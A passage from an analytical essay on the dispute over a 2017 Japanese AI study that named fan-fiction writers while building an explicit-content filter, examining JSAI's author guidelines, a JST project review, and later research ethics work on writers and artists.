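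The case also combined several possible causes of anger. The stories were explicit, and the researchers named the writers, called the writing obscene and wanted to build a filter. It is hard to tell from one dispute which of these would have been enough to cause it. This matters for writing rules, because requiring anonymity would deal with the names but not with the purpose of the research. A study that counted sentences in R-18 stories without identifying anyone would be a useful comparison. If fans objected to that as well, the names were not the whole problem. The project's other material, on farms and care robots, can't supply this comparison.

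A more serious weakness is that fan writers seem to have been represented by others without taking part themselves. In their abstract, Ema and colleagues mention only a debate among researchers. The project's final report, which covers the work up to March 2020, likewise describes the fan fiction case as an analysis of the discussion between fields. Its lists of members and collaborators include academics, students and an editor at a medical information company, but nobody listed as a fan writer. The closest the project came to meeting with writers was a workshop in May 2018, where novelists and playwrights interviewed computing researchers and wrote fiction based on the interviews. By then the journal had already accepted the article. One of the authors may write fan fiction under a pen name, but that would not make them a representative of the people in the table.

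The group was trying to establish what had wronged the writers, and the writers were the best people to correct a mistaken answer. There were also reasons to leave them alone. They had just had far more attention from researchers than they wanted, and an invitation to a seminar might have felt like more of the same. The rules were also for researchers, not writers. But anonymous interviews by text message would have been possible.

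JST's reviewers noticed a similar gap in the project as a whole. In their July 2020 evaluation, they praised the network Ema had built and thought it might be why Japanese AI researchers had begun to consider the social effects of their work. They were less impressed by the scholarship, noting that the people involved were mostly on the side promoting AI and had limited contact with those who were indifferent or hostile to it. They also complained that the project had not explained which values its interviews and field visits had revealed, or how those values conflicted. They did not discuss the fan fiction article, which is a partial exception because its title names privacy, property and power as the points in dispute.

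In the final report, the group acknowledged that it had not managed to evaluate its methods for making values visible quantitatively, and had not tested whether an arrangement that worked well for AIR could work elsewhere. A conference committee copying the method would therefore be relying on one group's experience, and the reviewers thought much of that group's success was due to Ema personally.

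### What JSAI asks of authors

JSAI is the obvious place to look for any change in submission guidelines. JSAI's notes for conference authors are one page long and contain six items on law and ethics. Applied to the 2017 study, they give mixed results:

| What JSAI asks | The 2017 study |
|---|---|
| Do not infringe other people's copyright, likeness, reputation or privacy | Copyright mostly fine; privacy doubtful; reputation arguable |
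| Quote published work only where necessary, mark the quotation clearly and give the source | Short, clearly marked quotations, but no source attached to each; made-up examples might have served |
| Do not infringe anyone's rights when quoting your own earlier work | Not relevant to the dispute |
| Make living individuals unidentifiable, and consider whether details about people are academically necessary | Failed on necessity; identifiability depends on how one treats a pen name |
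| Keep to the terms of any contract under which you obtained information | Depends on pixiv's terms of use at the time |
| Do not encourage crime | No problem |

The fourth item would have helped most. The researchers could have argued that a pen name does not identify a living individual, a point the notes leave open. But the item also includes an instruction to consider anonymity in light of academic need, and the analysis did not need the names. A reviewer using this page could have asked the researchers to delete two columns of the table, which might have prevented the dispute.

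The notes would not have helped a writer who objected to the research itself. They contain nothing about asking permission, quoting from behind an age restriction, or describing a community's work in terms it would reject. They also include no procedure for someone who finds their name in a paper. JSAI tells authors that they cannot normally replace or withdraw a paper after the deadline. That is sensible for planning a conference, but awkward when the harm becomes visible on the day the paper goes online.

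It is unclear whether the dispute is connected to these undated notes, which mention neither the 2017 study nor the 2019 paper. Osawa and colleagues announced their plan for new guidelines at JSAI's 2018 conference, so the idea had certainly reached the society. But the project's final report lists the group's achievements at length and includes no change to any society's rules. That is weak evidence against a link, at least up to early 2020, and there is no direct evidence for one.

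The history of JSAI's author guide for its journal, *人工知能学会 論文誌 原稿執筆案内*, is clearer. The society issued it as a separate document in February 2020 and last revised it in February 2025. Much of its content matches the conference notes, but in it the society also asks authors to take care that a paper does not lead to harassment of a third party. This request fits the fan writers' situation better than anything in those notes. If someone complains that a paper has violated their rights, the authors have to deal with the complaint and bear the responsibility.

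The journal guide also covers ethics review and informed consent, including consent from people whose information researchers collect. It requires authors to follow the codes of conduct of their own field or institution on these matters. Following the field's customs might have changed nothing in the 2017 study, because much of computing treated public text as free to use. The guide lists plagiarism, duplicate submission, gift authorship and growing public interest in AI as reasons for including this section, and does not mention fan fiction.

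Part of the guide could even encourage authors to identify the stories they studied. JSAI invites authors to submit their data with the paper, and normally publishes the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Authors can ask for an exception because of personal information or the customs of a research community, and JSAI reminds them of other people's rights. Still, a conscientious author might submit a list of the stories in a sample as supporting data.

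The journal can also reject a paper that includes, without a legitimate research reason, material that is socially inappropriate or contrary to public morals. A study of explicit fan fiction would presumably have such a reason, but the researchers might have to argue for it. In the project's reports for fiscal 2017 and 2018, Ema had already warned that awareness of diverse values could serve censorship or the imposition of morals rather than help people think. A committee that has learned that fan writers are sensitive about explicit work could use that knowledge to protect their names, or it could decide that the subject is too much trouble. The second response would have spared the writers in 2017, but it would also block sympathetic research on their genre. Ema's remedy was an annual public workshop where outsiders could criticise the project. JST's reviewers still thought the group had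 left itself too little time to examine its own work.

Fan studies had a more specific rule long before the dispute. The permission policy that Busse helped write for the journal *Transformative Works and Cultures* in 2007 also discouraged direct links to fans' blogs. Leaving out a link takes an author almost no effort. If the 2017 researchers had left out links to the stories, their readers would have had to search for the writers instead of clicking through to them.

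### What the authors mean by governance

The 2019 paper appeared in a special issue on ethical AI, where it probably seemed a little out of place. In the issue's introduction, *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues mainly discuss "how autonomous systems can be imbued with ethical values". Their examples are driverless cars and medical diagnosis. They distinguish machines designed to avoid unethical outcomes from machines that encode or learn ethical principles and act on them.

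A filter that keeps sexual text away from children is arguably what Winfield and colleagues call an implicit ethical agent. The filter's purpose was ethical in this sense, and it could have worked as intended. But ethical reasoning inside the finished filter would not have kept the writers' names out of the paper.

Ema and colleagues were interested in governance as well as the design of systems, and they seem to use "governance" largely to mean the rules and habits of the people who make AI. These include what a conference asks of its authors and what students learn about handling other people's writing. Such measures are modest compared with a law, but an academic society can adopt them quickly, and they apply at the stage where the 2017 study went wrong. They bind only people who want to publish with that society, which leaves out someone who uploads a dataset under a pseudonym.

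### Later research on writers and artists

Researchers who study fan fiction by computer now discuss the problem openly. In *Beyond Style* (2025), Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan argue that ethical questions should shape a study from the start, not just appear in a statement at the end. For close reading, they endorse the advice to get a writer's informed consent before citing a story, or else to give only the title and username without a link. For large quantitative studies, they think getting everyone's consent is impossible and perhaps not meaningful, since the findings concern general patterns rather than individuals. They still want researchers to ask whether they should collect so many stories just because they can.

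The 2017 study doesn't fit neatly into either of Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan's two categories. It was quantitative, but it had ten stories and reported a result for each. A researcher who followed the advice for quantitative work could have skipped consent and still exposed ten people. The advice for close reading has a weakness too, because the pixiv writers would have wanted their usernames left out. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan name four works with their writers' usernames, three of them by people who had labelled their stories as written with AI. Some fans strongly oppose such stories, so these writers might have preferred not to be used as examples.

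Websites for amateur fiction have been slower to make rules. In *How Generative AI will Transform Literature*, a 2026 conference paper, Kasai and Ohmukai examined 154 sites that accept novels and found that only 15 had a policy on AI. Only 0.08% of works carried a disclosure of AI use, which could mean that hardly any writers use AI or that few of those who do admit it. The policies mostly concern writers' own use of AI, such as whether it is allowed, whether it must be disclosed, and what penalties apply. They would apparently give little help to a writer who wants to know what AI researchers may do with a story.

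Ema returned to the conflict between AI researchers and creative people in a pilot study of image generators. *The Impacts of Text-to-Image Generative AI on Creative Professionals* (Ho, Ema and Tajmel, 2024) reports twelve interviews that Ho conducted between June and August 2023. Nine were with computer scientists at one university in Tokyo: five master's students, three doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher. The other three were with a lawyer, a professor of media industries, and two representatives of Arts Workers Japan, an association of freelance artists and entertainers.

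Most of the young computer scientists saw no problem in training a model on publicly available images, which they compared to the way people learn by looking. But they thought artists should be able to opt out. None saw image generators as a long-term threat to working artists, though several suspected they might feel differently if they were artists. They seldom thought about the ethics of their own research, and some worried that thinking too deeply about it would hold back innovation. They were, however, open to ethical guidelines and to consulting artists.

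The representatives of Arts Workers Japan, by contrast, said some artists they had surveyed felt that using their work without permission was like stealing the results of years of practice. Many feared that people would associate them with images made in their style, especially illegal ones. Going to court was too expensive and difficult for most, so the association wanted the government to set up consultation desks. The professor was more worried about how new comic artists would learn the trade. Established artists would probably keep their jobs, but newcomers train as assistants, drawing backgrounds and colouring, and AI could take over that work.

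The disagreement resembles the pixiv dispute, with one side starting from public access and the other from the maker's wishes. Twelve interviews can't show how common either view is, and only one of the nine computer scientists was a woman. Only one researcher had analysed the interviews, in a first pass. But the design improves on a debate among scholars in one respect, because it included representatives of artists. Ho and colleagues say that interviews with individual creative workers should follow.

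### The paper's reception

There is little sign that other researchers or institutions have taken up the 2019 paper. The project's report for fiscal 2018 mentions the paper's publication as part of the international interest in AIR, and the final report counts it among the project's results. To show that organisations abroad had used its work, Ema's group pointed to its English report on AI and employment, which the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada had cited. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan do not mention the 2019 paper in their discussion of research ethics, although it deals with the same problem. The 2024 pilot study, which Ema co-wrote, does not list it in its references either.
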